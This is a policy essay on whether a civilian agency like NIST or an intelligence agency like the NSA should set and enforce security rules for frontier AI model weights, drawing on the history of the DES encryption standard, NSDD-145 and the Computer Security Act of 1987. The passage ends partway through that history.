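# Civilian or Intelligence Agency Control over the Security of Frontier AI Model Weights

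## What is being protected, and which agencies could protect it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A few American companies hold the weights of the most capable models. Foreign intelligence services want them because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The United States has not settled which agency should write and enforce the rules for guarding them. One candidate is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body that writes technical standards in the open. Another is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects classified and military systems. Policymakers had much the same argument about encryption from the 1970s onwards. Congress settled it for the government's own unclassified computers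 in the Computer Security Act of 1987, but the model weights now in question belong to private companies.

### Theft, misuse and distillation

The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses "weights" for all the learnable parameters that a developer derives by training a model on massive datasets. These parameters are numbers that start close to random. Training adjusts them gradually, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model's predictions become good. The developer then saves them as a set of files, which hold the result of most of what was spent on the model, including data, computing time and researchers' failed attempts. A thief with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without paying for any of that. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and nobody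 can disable the copy afterwards.

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). As of December 2025, the report adds, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from researchers at RAND, the security firm Irregular and elsewhere, cautions that public disclosures cover only a fraction of the attacks on targets this valuable, so the lack of confirmed cases offers little reassurance. Victims and spies both have little reason to disclose a successful attack.

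Ordinary customers don't have access to the weights. They send text to the developer's computers, through a chat page or an API (an interface for other programs), and get text back. OpenAI said in October 2023 that API access keeps the weights and source code under control, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A customer can still misuse the service, for instance by asking for help with a cyberattack, but the developer can see the request, refuse it, close the account or retrain the model. These controls no longer work if someone steals the weights. The thief has no reputation or customers to lose, and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

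Distillation lies somewhere between the two. A rival sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. Developers also use the technique legitimately to make small, cheap models from large ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended that practice in July 2026 while condemning covert, industrial-scale copying. The administration was then accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic had already alleged in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax put 16 million exchanges through its Claude model from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Defense One (2026) reported. The figures are Anthropic's own and average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be hard to notice in any single account.

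Distillation gives the copyist a model with different weights that behaves like the original on the kinds of questions the copyist asked, but may not on others. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios acknowledged in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models. The copies can still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes his warning that copyists can also remove safeguards. Someone who steals the weights gets the original model with its full capabilities.

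Policymakers in Washington use the word "theft" for both stealing weights and distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, is about distillation. Its main instruments, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains, are an official assessment of who is doing the copying, a public list of offenders and optional sanctions. The defences against the two hardly overlap, since securing the stored weights does not stop a customer from distilling the model by querying it, and software that detects fake accounts does not stop an employee from copying the weights to a hard drive.

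### Four things a government can do about theft

Gekker and colleagues argue that a security standard must settle which components need securing, what threats they face and how much protection is adequate for each. They want requirements that an inspector could measure, such as encryption, access controls and a segmented network, instead of an instruction to "adequately protect" the weights. RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, still needs detail of this kind. A civilian standards body that works in the open can know encryption thoroughly and still have to guess at the threats, because government agencies and very large companies see attacks that never reach the published literature.

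Checking compliance is different work from setting standards. An inspector reads logs, interviews staff and may hire people to try to break in. Gekker and colleagues had 14 people from industry, government and civil society score a list of priorities that included auditing and standards as separate items. Protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems came seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and they disclose the conflict. A government can inspect companies itself or approve private firms to do it. Either way, the inspector learns exactly where a company is weak, so it matters who the inspector works for.

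Enforcement means imposing consequences on a company that fails to meet security requirements. A government could withhold permission to release a model, refuse to buy from the company, or deny it the protection from lawsuits that rivals with better security receive. Some of these measures need a new statute. The most relevant federal arrangements in 2026 are voluntary. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June directive on AI in national security, agencies are to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI technologies.

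The government can also provide help that a company cannot buy. The partnerships in the White House memorandum may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses, stronger physical and cyber security for data centres, assistance with vetting staff, and research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". A commercial background check typically covers criminal records and past employment. A government clearance investigation examines a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, sometimes with a polygraph, and a false answer can bring legal penalties as well as dismissal. As examples of the insider threat, Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. A company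 also needs cleared staff to receive classified intelligence.

These four functions could be split among agencies. An intelligence agency could supply warnings to a civilian body that writes the standard, and a third agency with powers over trade or procurement could punish companies that ignore the standard. But the civilian body would have to trust intelligence that it may be unable to publish, and the third agency would have to defend a rule that it did not write.

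### Testing what a model can do

Protecting model weights from theft does not involve capability testing, which finds out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company. Governments do that testing for other reasons, mainly to learn what users could do with a model once it is released. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements under which CAISI, its AI testing and standards centre, would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on testing for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the group's founding members, which include the NSA, ten Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Biologists are useful in a group that tests models for these risks, but they would have little to contribute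 to securing a server.

Testing how dangerous a model is and protecting its weights are separate jobs, though test results can show which weights deserve the most expensive protection. The two have also become linked politically. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the NSA Director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, records that OpenAI and others objected and wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations. Their objection concerned testing, and may or may not apply to protecting weights, which requires different work and knowledge.

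### The candidate agencies

Section 3003 of title 50 of the US Code lists the members of the Intelligence Community. An intelligence agency is an agency on that list, and its main job is to collect and analyse information, much of it secret, for the president, the armed forces and other officials. In this dispute, a civilian agency is one outside both the Intelligence Community and the military. The distinction is not always clear, because the CIA is an intelligence agency but not part of the armed forces, and the Energy Department is a civilian department whose intelligence office is on the statutory list.

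The centres' names have also become confusing. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), and NIST's centre and the NSA's now both use the new term in their names.

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and publishes standards and guidelines that private companies may generally adopt or ignore. CAISI started as the US AI Safety Institute and changed its name in June 2025 and again in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's current mandate, which covers security guidelines and help with voluntary standards, both relevant to theft, as well as unclassified evaluations of what models can do.

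Commerce also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Unlike NIST, it can impose restrictions and penalties. Its work on AI had centred on chips and the machines that make them, but Horizon notes that in June 2026 Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and gives security guidance to operators of critical infrastructure. Its directives bind civilian federal agencies but not AI companies. One directive now requires those agencies to deal with the highest-risk vulnerabilities within three days. According to Horizon's mid-2026 guide, CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

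The Energy Department has long guarded nuclear secrets and material. It oversees 17 national laboratories, including three weapons laboratories with classified facilities, and in 2024 it and Anthropic carried out the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Because it is a civilian department accustomed to secret work, it fits the distinction between civilian and intelligence agencies less well than any other candidate.

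The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and, under the June memorandum, leads on deciding what they should collect and analyse about foreign AI. The office's most natural contribution would therefore be to warn which governments are trying to obtain American weights, and how.

The NSA is a military intelligence agency. It sits inside the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, and its director, a general, also commands US Cyber Command. As "National Manager", the director is responsible for national security systems, meaning government systems that are classified or serve intelligence or military purposes. The agency set up its AI Security Center in 2023. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the centre's purpose was to promote the secure adoption of AI in the national security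 enterprise and among defence contractors. The centre's own page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines security to include protecting models from theft. A developer that sells to the military falls easily within the centre's remit, and other developers can still work with it voluntarily.

The NSA also both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones. Suppose its analysts find a flaw in a processor that American AI companies and a foreign defence ministry both use. Telling the manufacturer would make the companies safer but lose the NSA a way into the ministry, while keeping quiet would leave the companies exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. A purely defensive agency would not face this choice, but it might also never have found the flaw. The NSA advertises its "hacker mindset" as a qualification for defence, and the claim has some merit, since people who steal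 secrets from well-guarded networks for a living know which protections don't work.

Four tests bear on whether a civilian body or an intelligence agency should set and enforce the rules for protecting weights: expertise, secrecy, civil liberties and legitimacy. The agency needs expertise in both how hostile states steal information and how AI companies train and run their models. Some secrecy may be necessary because the people writing a standard may need classified intelligence, but outsiders can find mistakes only in a standard they can read. Civil liberties matter because AI companies store their users' private conversations, and an agency with access to a company's systems for one purpose might use that access for another. Legitimacy depends on whether the agency has legal authority for what it does, whether Congress and the courts can correct it, and whether developers and allied governments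 would accept its rules.

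## The first dispute over civilian encryption, 1973 to 1983

NIST and the NSA first worked together on a security standard in the 1970s, when NIST was still the National Bureau of Standards (NBS). The standard was for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. The Brooks Act of 1965 had made NBS responsible for federal computer standards, and in 1972 the bureau decided that agencies needed one published cipher for their unclassified data. Few people outside the military and intelligence agencies knew how to design one. NBS invited proposals in May 1973. Smid and Branstad, who worked at the bureau, recall in *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988) that it also asked the NSA to evaluate the proposals, or to supply a cipher if none arrived.

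NBS received few proposals, and the NSA found none of them suitable. NBS asked again in August 1974, and this time IBM submitted a cipher. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM had a commercial reason for working on encryption: a bank wanted to protect the messages between its computer and its cash machines. Without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could record the message authorising a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty.

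The NSA already knew IBM's work because it had reviewed the company's patent applications to decide whether the ciphers should be classified. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1987), in *The Data Encryption Standard*, reports that the NSA chose not to classify them and suggested that IBM submit one to NBS with some modification. On the NSA's advice, IBM then shortened the key to 56 bits and altered the cipher's substitution tables, or S-boxes.

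The cipher takes 64 bits of a message at a time and splits them into halves. In each of 16 rounds it mixes one half with bits of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. Every other step is linear, so without good S-boxes the cipher would be trivial to break. Whoever chose the numbers in the tables could make the cipher strong, or perhaps plant a weakness that nobody else would notice.

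NBS published the full cipher in March 1975 and adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. At the NSA's request, IBM did not publish its reasons for choosing the cipher's tables.

### The argument over 56 bits

Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford, had expected trouble. In his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), he recalls reasoning in 1974 that the NSA would not want a national standard too strong for it to break, but would get "a terrible black eye" if anyone caught it endorsing a weak one. When he saw the proposal, he thought the basic design might be sound but the key was too short. He first estimated that a $650 million machine could find a key in a week. He and his colleague Martin Hellman eventually lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day.

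A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16. Hellman wrote to NBS in October 1975 describing a machine with a million chips, each of which would test a million keys a second. The machine could try every key in about 20 hours, and on average would find the right one after ten. Hellman thought the cipher "probably secure against commercial assault" but possibly very vulnerable to an intelligence organisation. He and Diffie set out the case at length in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977).

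Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of searching for it. Hellman's machine would need 213 days instead of 20 hours if the key were eight bits longer, and he and Diffie believed that a quick search would then cost more than even an intelligence agency could spend. If the key were eight bits shorter, the search would take less than five minutes, and almost any organisation of reasonable size could afford a slower machine to find it.

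NBS replied by holding a workshop of engineers in August 1976. Its staff pointed out that the bureau's own DES equipment would take about 17,000 years to try every key. But that figure was for one device, and Hellman proposed running a million in parallel, which would cut the time to about six days. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) gave a more serious answer, estimating that a machine that could search all the keys in a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and that nobody could have one running before 1990. The machine needed chips that combined high speed, low power and low cost, which were then available only separately.

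By then the two sides were close on price and disagreed mainly about the date. A date in the 1990s might be good enough for a bank transfer, which matters for a few days, but not for a medical record or a confidential diplomatic message that an eavesdropper could store and decrypt later. According to Smid and Branstad, the vendors and prospective users at the workshops agreed that a longer key would add little to the cost. They still accepted 56 bits as adequate for 10 to 15 years, and there was concern that changing the length would make the products impossible to export. NBS kept the key length and promised to review the standard every five years.

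A second workshop, on the mathematics, looked for a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let whoever planted it read encrypted messages. Participants found none, but they complained that they could not fully assess the design because some of the criteria behind it were secret.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, then had its staff investigate with access to classified material. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but that it had not tampered with the design in any way and that IBM had made all the decisions. The committee said it was in no position to settle the scientific argument over the key, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five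 to ten years.

### Sound tables and a short key

Evidence about the tables came in 1990, when the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. The machine mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out when he compares the two inputs to an S-box. If a given input difference tends to produce a particular output difference, he can trace the probable differences through the 16 rounds and work back to the key.

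DES resisted this attack much better than it would have with random tables. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir note Coppersmith's disclosure that his team at IBM had known of the method in 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight could lead to the same output difference. Other rules forced any trail of differences to pass through many S-boxes, which made its chance of holding from start to finish tiny. An attacker would need the target machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10^14 messages of his choosing, which Coppersmith reasonably calls infeasible.

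Coppersmith also says the team kept the design criteria secret because, after discussions with the NSA, it concluded that publishing them would reveal the attack. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would lose an advantage over other countries if it became known. Coppersmith helped design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, but anyone can check the published tables against his criteria.

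According to a declassified NSA history quoted in Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher "against all except brute-force attacks", meaning attacks that try every key. The agency also tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. The Senate committee's public summary did not mention the request for 48. A cipher with no shortcuts and a short key would suit an agency with a dual mission, since only an attacker with a great deal of money could read the traffic. The history doesn't prove that this was the motive, but it makes Diffie's 1974 suspicion look well founded.

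Searching for keys became steadily cheaper. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would use only mature technology and find a key in three and a half hours on average. In 1997 volunteers with ordinary computers on the internet found a key in five months, and in 1998 another group took 39 days. Later in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a civil liberties group) and two companies broke the record with a machine built to search for keys, according to their page on the *DES Key Search Project*. Diffie wrote that the published plans would let anyone extract keys in days at a reasonable price. NIST later replaced DES through an open competition.

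The government's engineers were not obviously wrong about 1990, since nobody had publicly demonstrated such a machine by then. But the five to ten years cited in the Senate inquiry had passed by 1988, and DES was still the federal standard in 1998. Diffie also pointed out that any message encrypted with DES was now exposed if an eavesdropper had kept a copy.

The NSA deserved more trust about the tables than its critics gave it, and less about the key length. Outsiders in 1977 had no good way to tell which advice to trust, because the agency would explain neither piece. They judged the key length best, because the published specification let anyone do the arithmetic. They could only guess at the motives behind the tables, and many guessed wrong. The secrecy protected something of value, but it also caused years of suspicion about the standard that a candid explanation would have removed.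 The Senate inquiry tried to make up for the missing explanation by having people with clearances inspect the work on everyone else's behalf. It was right about the tampering, but it couldn't judge the key length independently, and readers of its short summary had to take the rest on trust. An agency that based rules for model weights on classified reports of attacks would be asking developers for similar trust.

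### Secrecy orders and the review of papers

According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the NSA also feared that academic publications would alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own ciphers, leading them to adopt better ones, and would help them break American ciphers. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers warning that papers at a forthcoming conference might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, and the Senate inquiry found that he had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, but Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) reports that professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure that their universities would back them legally.

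The agency had a more formal power over inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believed that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". No court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate. In April 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order for a cipher device. Violating it could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, though his department might already have sent the technical report describing the device to anyone who asked for it. The government withdrew the order in June after extensive press coverage. At about the same time, three inventors received an order for a cheap voice scrambler, and the government lifted that order in October.

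Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, called the Davida order a well-meaning mistake by a middle-level employee. He had approved the scrambler order himself when his reviewers disagreed, because he believed that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". He later required a board of senior staff to agree before the agency sought an order. In October 1978 he gave the first press interview by any NSA director. He asked for a "dialogue" with academics and indicated that he wanted something like the government's power to classify private atomic energy research. In January 1979 he warned in a public speech that non-governmental cryptography could damage national security.

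In a May 1978 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. It thought that review before publication might be lawful if it had narrow guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. The opinion was not public until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980. Inman said that he disagreed with it and that it did not bind the NSA.

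The NSA also sought influence over cryptographic research through its funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that pays for much university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had already looked for such an authority and found none. Fred Weingarten, the foundation official who met them, agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret objections. He noted for his files that the government should give the NSA such a large domestic responsibility "only after the most serious debate at higher levels of government". In August 1980 the foundation nevertheless told Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, that it would not fund parts of his proposal, which the NSA wanted to fund instead. Adleman did not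 want the NSA's money, and the foundation approved his grant that December on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them.

The Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980, proposed a compromise on publication. Its nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Under their voluntary scheme, authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take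 part or obey the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would be a first step to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still worried that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged the scheme a failure and wanted Congress to authorise a limited review by statute. The low number of objections suggests that ordinary papers were less dangerous than Inman's warnings implied, though researchers doing the most sensitive work could have chosen not to submit it. Such a scheme was also easy to run in cryptography, where a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, published fewer than 100 papers a year.

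None of this settled which agency should be in charge of civilian encryption. In December 1979 a subcommittee of the National Security Council had asked the Defense and Commerce Departments to propose a national policy jointly, according to a study for NTIA, Commerce's telecommunications agency. The two departments still shared responsibility in 1984, when President Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that gave the NSA by far the larger share.

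## The 1984 directive and the Computer Security Act of 1987

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) traces the directive to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer. After watching it, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could really happen. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in an internal memorandum that the agency had "engineered" the directive, which took the job of securing government systems away from NBS. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memorandum and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, its page on the later Act.

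The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House 1984), treated telephone networks and computers as one problem, because agencies were connecting the two and a spy could attack either to get the same information. Agencies had to protect classified systems by whatever means were necessary, and "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security in proportion to the threat. The government would encourage, advise and sometimes help private companies. An earlier draft had aimed to protect "the Nation's" systems, but the same sentence in the version Reagan signed refers to "the government's" systems.

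The reason for protecting unclassified information was that an enemy could learn secrets by combining it. A fuel order, a freight booking and a change to a leave roster may each be harmless, but someone who reads all three might work out when a military unit is moving. The argument is sound, but it sets no obvious limit on what to protect, since almost any record might reveal something when combined with others.

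### The NSA Director as national manager

A steering group of cabinet members, under the president's national security adviser, oversaw the policy. Below it, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NTISSC), chaired by Assistant Secretary of Defense Donald Latham, wrote the operating rules for the whole government. Reed (1985) counted ten Defense Department members among the NTISSC's 22 in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, testimony for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology later counted 12 from defense and intelligence in its report *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), probably by adding the CIA and the FBI.

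The Secretary of Defense was responsible for carrying out the policy, and the NSA Director acted for him as "national manager". The director could "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for the security of telecommunications and computers. He could also assess how vulnerable government systems were, run a centre to certify secure products, review agencies' security budgets every year and ask agencies for information. He was the steering group's executive secretary, and NSA employees staffed the committee's permanent office. NBS could still issue computer security standards, but only with the steering group's approval.

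Under the directive, the director needed a department head's permission to examine the department's facilities and had to tell the head before monitoring its communications. Each department remained responsible for its own security. The director's main power over civilian agencies was therefore a veto on standards.

GAO at first cautiously welcomed the directive. A House subcommittee had complained in April 1984 that nobody was leading the government's work on computer security, and in June 1985 Reed told the subcommittee that NSDD-145 was a step in the right direction. But he wanted to know what "sensitive" meant. If the steering group defined it broadly, it could include the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials, the Federal Aviation Administration's flight safety data and the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. He also pointed out that the directive overlapped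 with NBS's role under the Brooks Act, so an agency that received conflicting instructions from NBS and the steering group would not know which to follow.

That September, GAO was more critical in testimony before a subcommittee chaired by Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who had written the Brooks Act. In *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985*, Socolar (1985) argued that the Defense Department treated cost as "a decidedly secondary factor" when it protected something, whereas NBS weighed the cost against the risk. The government was therefore likely to overspend on protecting unclassified data if the military took the lead. Socolar accepted that the loss of such data could hurt the country, but he did not think this meant the Defense Department had to decide what to do about it. He wanted Congress to assign that responsibility.

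### Poindexter's policy and the database companies

On 29 October 1986 John Poindexter, by then the national security adviser, sent departments the *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter 1986). It defined sensitive information as any unclassified information whose disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those interests included economic, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement information, and the list was explicitly incomplete. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, later called the definition "totally inclusionary" because it covered all data that anyone would spend money on. A year before the policy was issued, Latham had assured Brooks's subcommittee that the directive concerned only information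 affecting national security.

The policy applied to federal agencies and their contractors. The head of each agency, not the NSA, decided which of its information was sensitive, using the NSA's guidance on what adversaries were looking for, and consulted the NSA on threats and protection "as appropriate". EPIC describes the policy as extending the NSA's authority to non-government systems, but the text does not go that far. The 1984 directive did, however, instruct the committee to identify private systems that held sensitive information so that the government could encourage their owners to protect them.

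Database companies had good reason to fear that the government would go beyond encouragement. The White House did not announce the policy or publish it for comment. According to Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987), the first public hint came on 11 November 1986, when Diane Fountaine, a Pentagon official, spoke at the Information Industry Association's convention in New York. She told the companies that the question was not whether to protect information but "where will the controls be applied?" Her audience wanted to know how they could refuse customers or police their own systems.

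One of those present was Jack Simpson, the president of Mead Data Central, which ran the LEXIS and NEXIS databases and had nearly 200,000 users. Mead said that an Air Force team and officials from the CIA and the FBI had already approached it. They had asked for the names of its subscribers and asked what it might do if the government restricted information. Rather than risk a confrontation, Mead removed the unclassified technical data that the government had supplied and dropped the database of the National Technical Information Service, the Commerce Department office that distributes federal research reports.

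By the summer of 1986, the Air Force was considering restricting foreigners' access to unclassified databases, both public and private. Rick Conn alerted other computer users to the plan in an online message that July, quoting the newspaper of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which opposed it. A 1984 Pentagon paper had argued that commercial databases saved Soviet military industries years of research and millions of roubles. It recommended screening entries before adding them to public databases, or limiting some databases to American and allied defence contractors. Physics Today's *In rough waters. White House cancels controls on databases* (1987) notes that the paper cited no evidence for the savings.

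Pentagon officials gave different accounts of how far the policy went. Francis Sobieszczyk, who ran a Pentagon office for scientific information, said that it affected only the Defense Department's own databases and communications links. Latham said that "sensitive" was not a new level of classification and meant only that the information needed some protection. These assurances were of little use to a company that the Air Force had just visited and that could not look up the rule in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations.

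### Skill, threat and the cost of a second centre

The NSA's supporters could point to civilian agencies' poor record of securing their own systems. GAO surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies in 1985 and found all of them vulnerable. Only five had at least some physical, technical and administrative safeguards, and only two provided adequate training for computer staff. In a later review of nine agencies that were building important new systems, GAO found that eight had done no risk analysis and none had included security in the system's requirements.

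Latham and two NSA officials told the House science committee's transportation subcommittee in June 1985 that the agency had the experience to fix this. It already supplied the equipment that encrypted classified messages, and it ran a centre for computer security. Kammer agreed that the NSA had technical skills that NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to both the military and private customers, thought the NSA more methodical about communications security and NBS more laissez-faire. But he saw little difference between them in training people in computer security.

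The foreign threat was also real, and the NSA knew of it from its own interception work. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in October 1986 that spying, including intrusions into electronic files, had caused "a staggering loss of sensitive information".

Most of the computer crime that Congress heard about, however, involved insiders. A survey by the American Bar Association found that people who already had access were the most likely offenders. Richard Kusserow, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, led a study based on interviews with people convicted of defrauding federal computer systems. They were typically young and well regarded at work, and most knew about their agency's security measures but thought them weak. Preventing such fraud depends more on auditors and attentive managers than on codebreakers. The studies would have missed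 a competent foreign spy because they relied on victims who had noticed a loss or offenders who had been caught.

The NSA also argued that putting NBS in charge would be wasteful. Its director, Lieutenant General William Odom, testified in February 1987 that a bill to do so would "essentially build a duplication", with one programme for civilian computers and another for the military. Latham agreed that the NSA and the Defense Department were already doing most of what the bill would assign to NBS. The House report contains no estimate from either man of what the duplication would cost.

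The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost NBS $4 million to $5 million a year, about half of it for research. The rest of the government would spend $20 million to $25 million in 1988 on security plans and training, and $15 million to $20 million a year after that. This included about $15 million a year for some 250 specialists who would evaluate the security of computer systems and train other staff. Spending on these specialists comes closest to the duplication that Odom described, because the NSA's centre already did such evaluations. Including NBS's costs, the total was about $20 million a year, little more than 0.1 per cent of the $15 billion the government spent annually on computing. The estimate assumed that the NSA's centre would help NBS, so the cost would have been higher if the two agencies had not cooperated.

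### The case for civilian control

Brooks thought the NSA's habits were the danger. He told the House science committee's transportation subcommittee in June 1985 that the agency "has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". An agency that exists to keep secrets is harmed when one gets out, but it is little affected when a chemist can't find a paper or a voter can't find a government record. By 1987 Brooks was calling the directive an "unprecedented expansion of the military's influence into our society".

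The witnesses in February 1987 gave more specific objections. Simpson argued that unclassified information undergoes no "magical transformation" when typed into a computer. If a library could lend the printed report, he saw no reason to restrict the electronic copy. John Richardson of the IEEE feared that American industry would lose access to needed technical information. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that no published statute set out the NSA's powers, and that a citizen would have no clear way to overturn its decisions about sensitive information. Banks objected because the NSA had said it would not recertify DES, the civilian cipher, after 1988. BankAmerica's communications security manager said this was already slowing work on the security of electronic payments.

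GAO sided with the civilian agencies. Socolar (1987), in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, told Brooks's subcommittee that the directive and the Poindexter policy gave the military a "worrisome" degree of control over civilian information. Restricting unclassified data requires weighing security against the free flow of information, technical progress and business interests. Socolar doubted that a structure dominated by the Defense Department and the NSA would give the other three enough weight. He also warned that a civilian agency could be overzealous, because people tend to restrict access to any file labeled "sensitive", whoever applies the label.

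Members of Congress also objected to how the White House had made the policy. Dan Glickman, the Kansas Democrat who chaired the transportation subcommittee, noted that a rule issued as a national security directive could escape public notice, ordinary rulemaking procedures and congressional oversight. Kusserow, whose department was the largest civilian one, testified that he had not seen NSDD-145 and had played no part in drafting it. Robert Conley, a former Treasury official who had worked on the directive, replied that the review had lasted nearly a year and that every agency had been invited to the meetings. Both accounts may be true, since an invitation to a department might not reach its inspector general, but Conley's reply did not address Glickman's concern about public notice and congressional oversight.

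The critics had little evidence that the NSA had misused its new position at NBS. Kammer testified that the two agencies had worked well together and that no conflict had yet arisen, but he supported the bill because it would remove the potential for one. His colleague James Burrows had said in 1985 that the directive was "slightly confusing in who has control" but had done little harm to the bureau's work. Mead's decision to delete its own data, made without any formal order, was better evidence of harm.

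### How the bill passed

Glickman's first bill, in June 1985, was mainly about training. It would have required NBS to develop guidelines and agencies to teach their staff about computer security. Brooks's committee then enlarged it into a civilian alternative to the NTISSC. The House science committee approved a compromise unanimously in June 1986. Representative George Brown told the committee that NSDD-145 was a "long-overdue step" towards central leadership, but that its structure heavily favoured the military.

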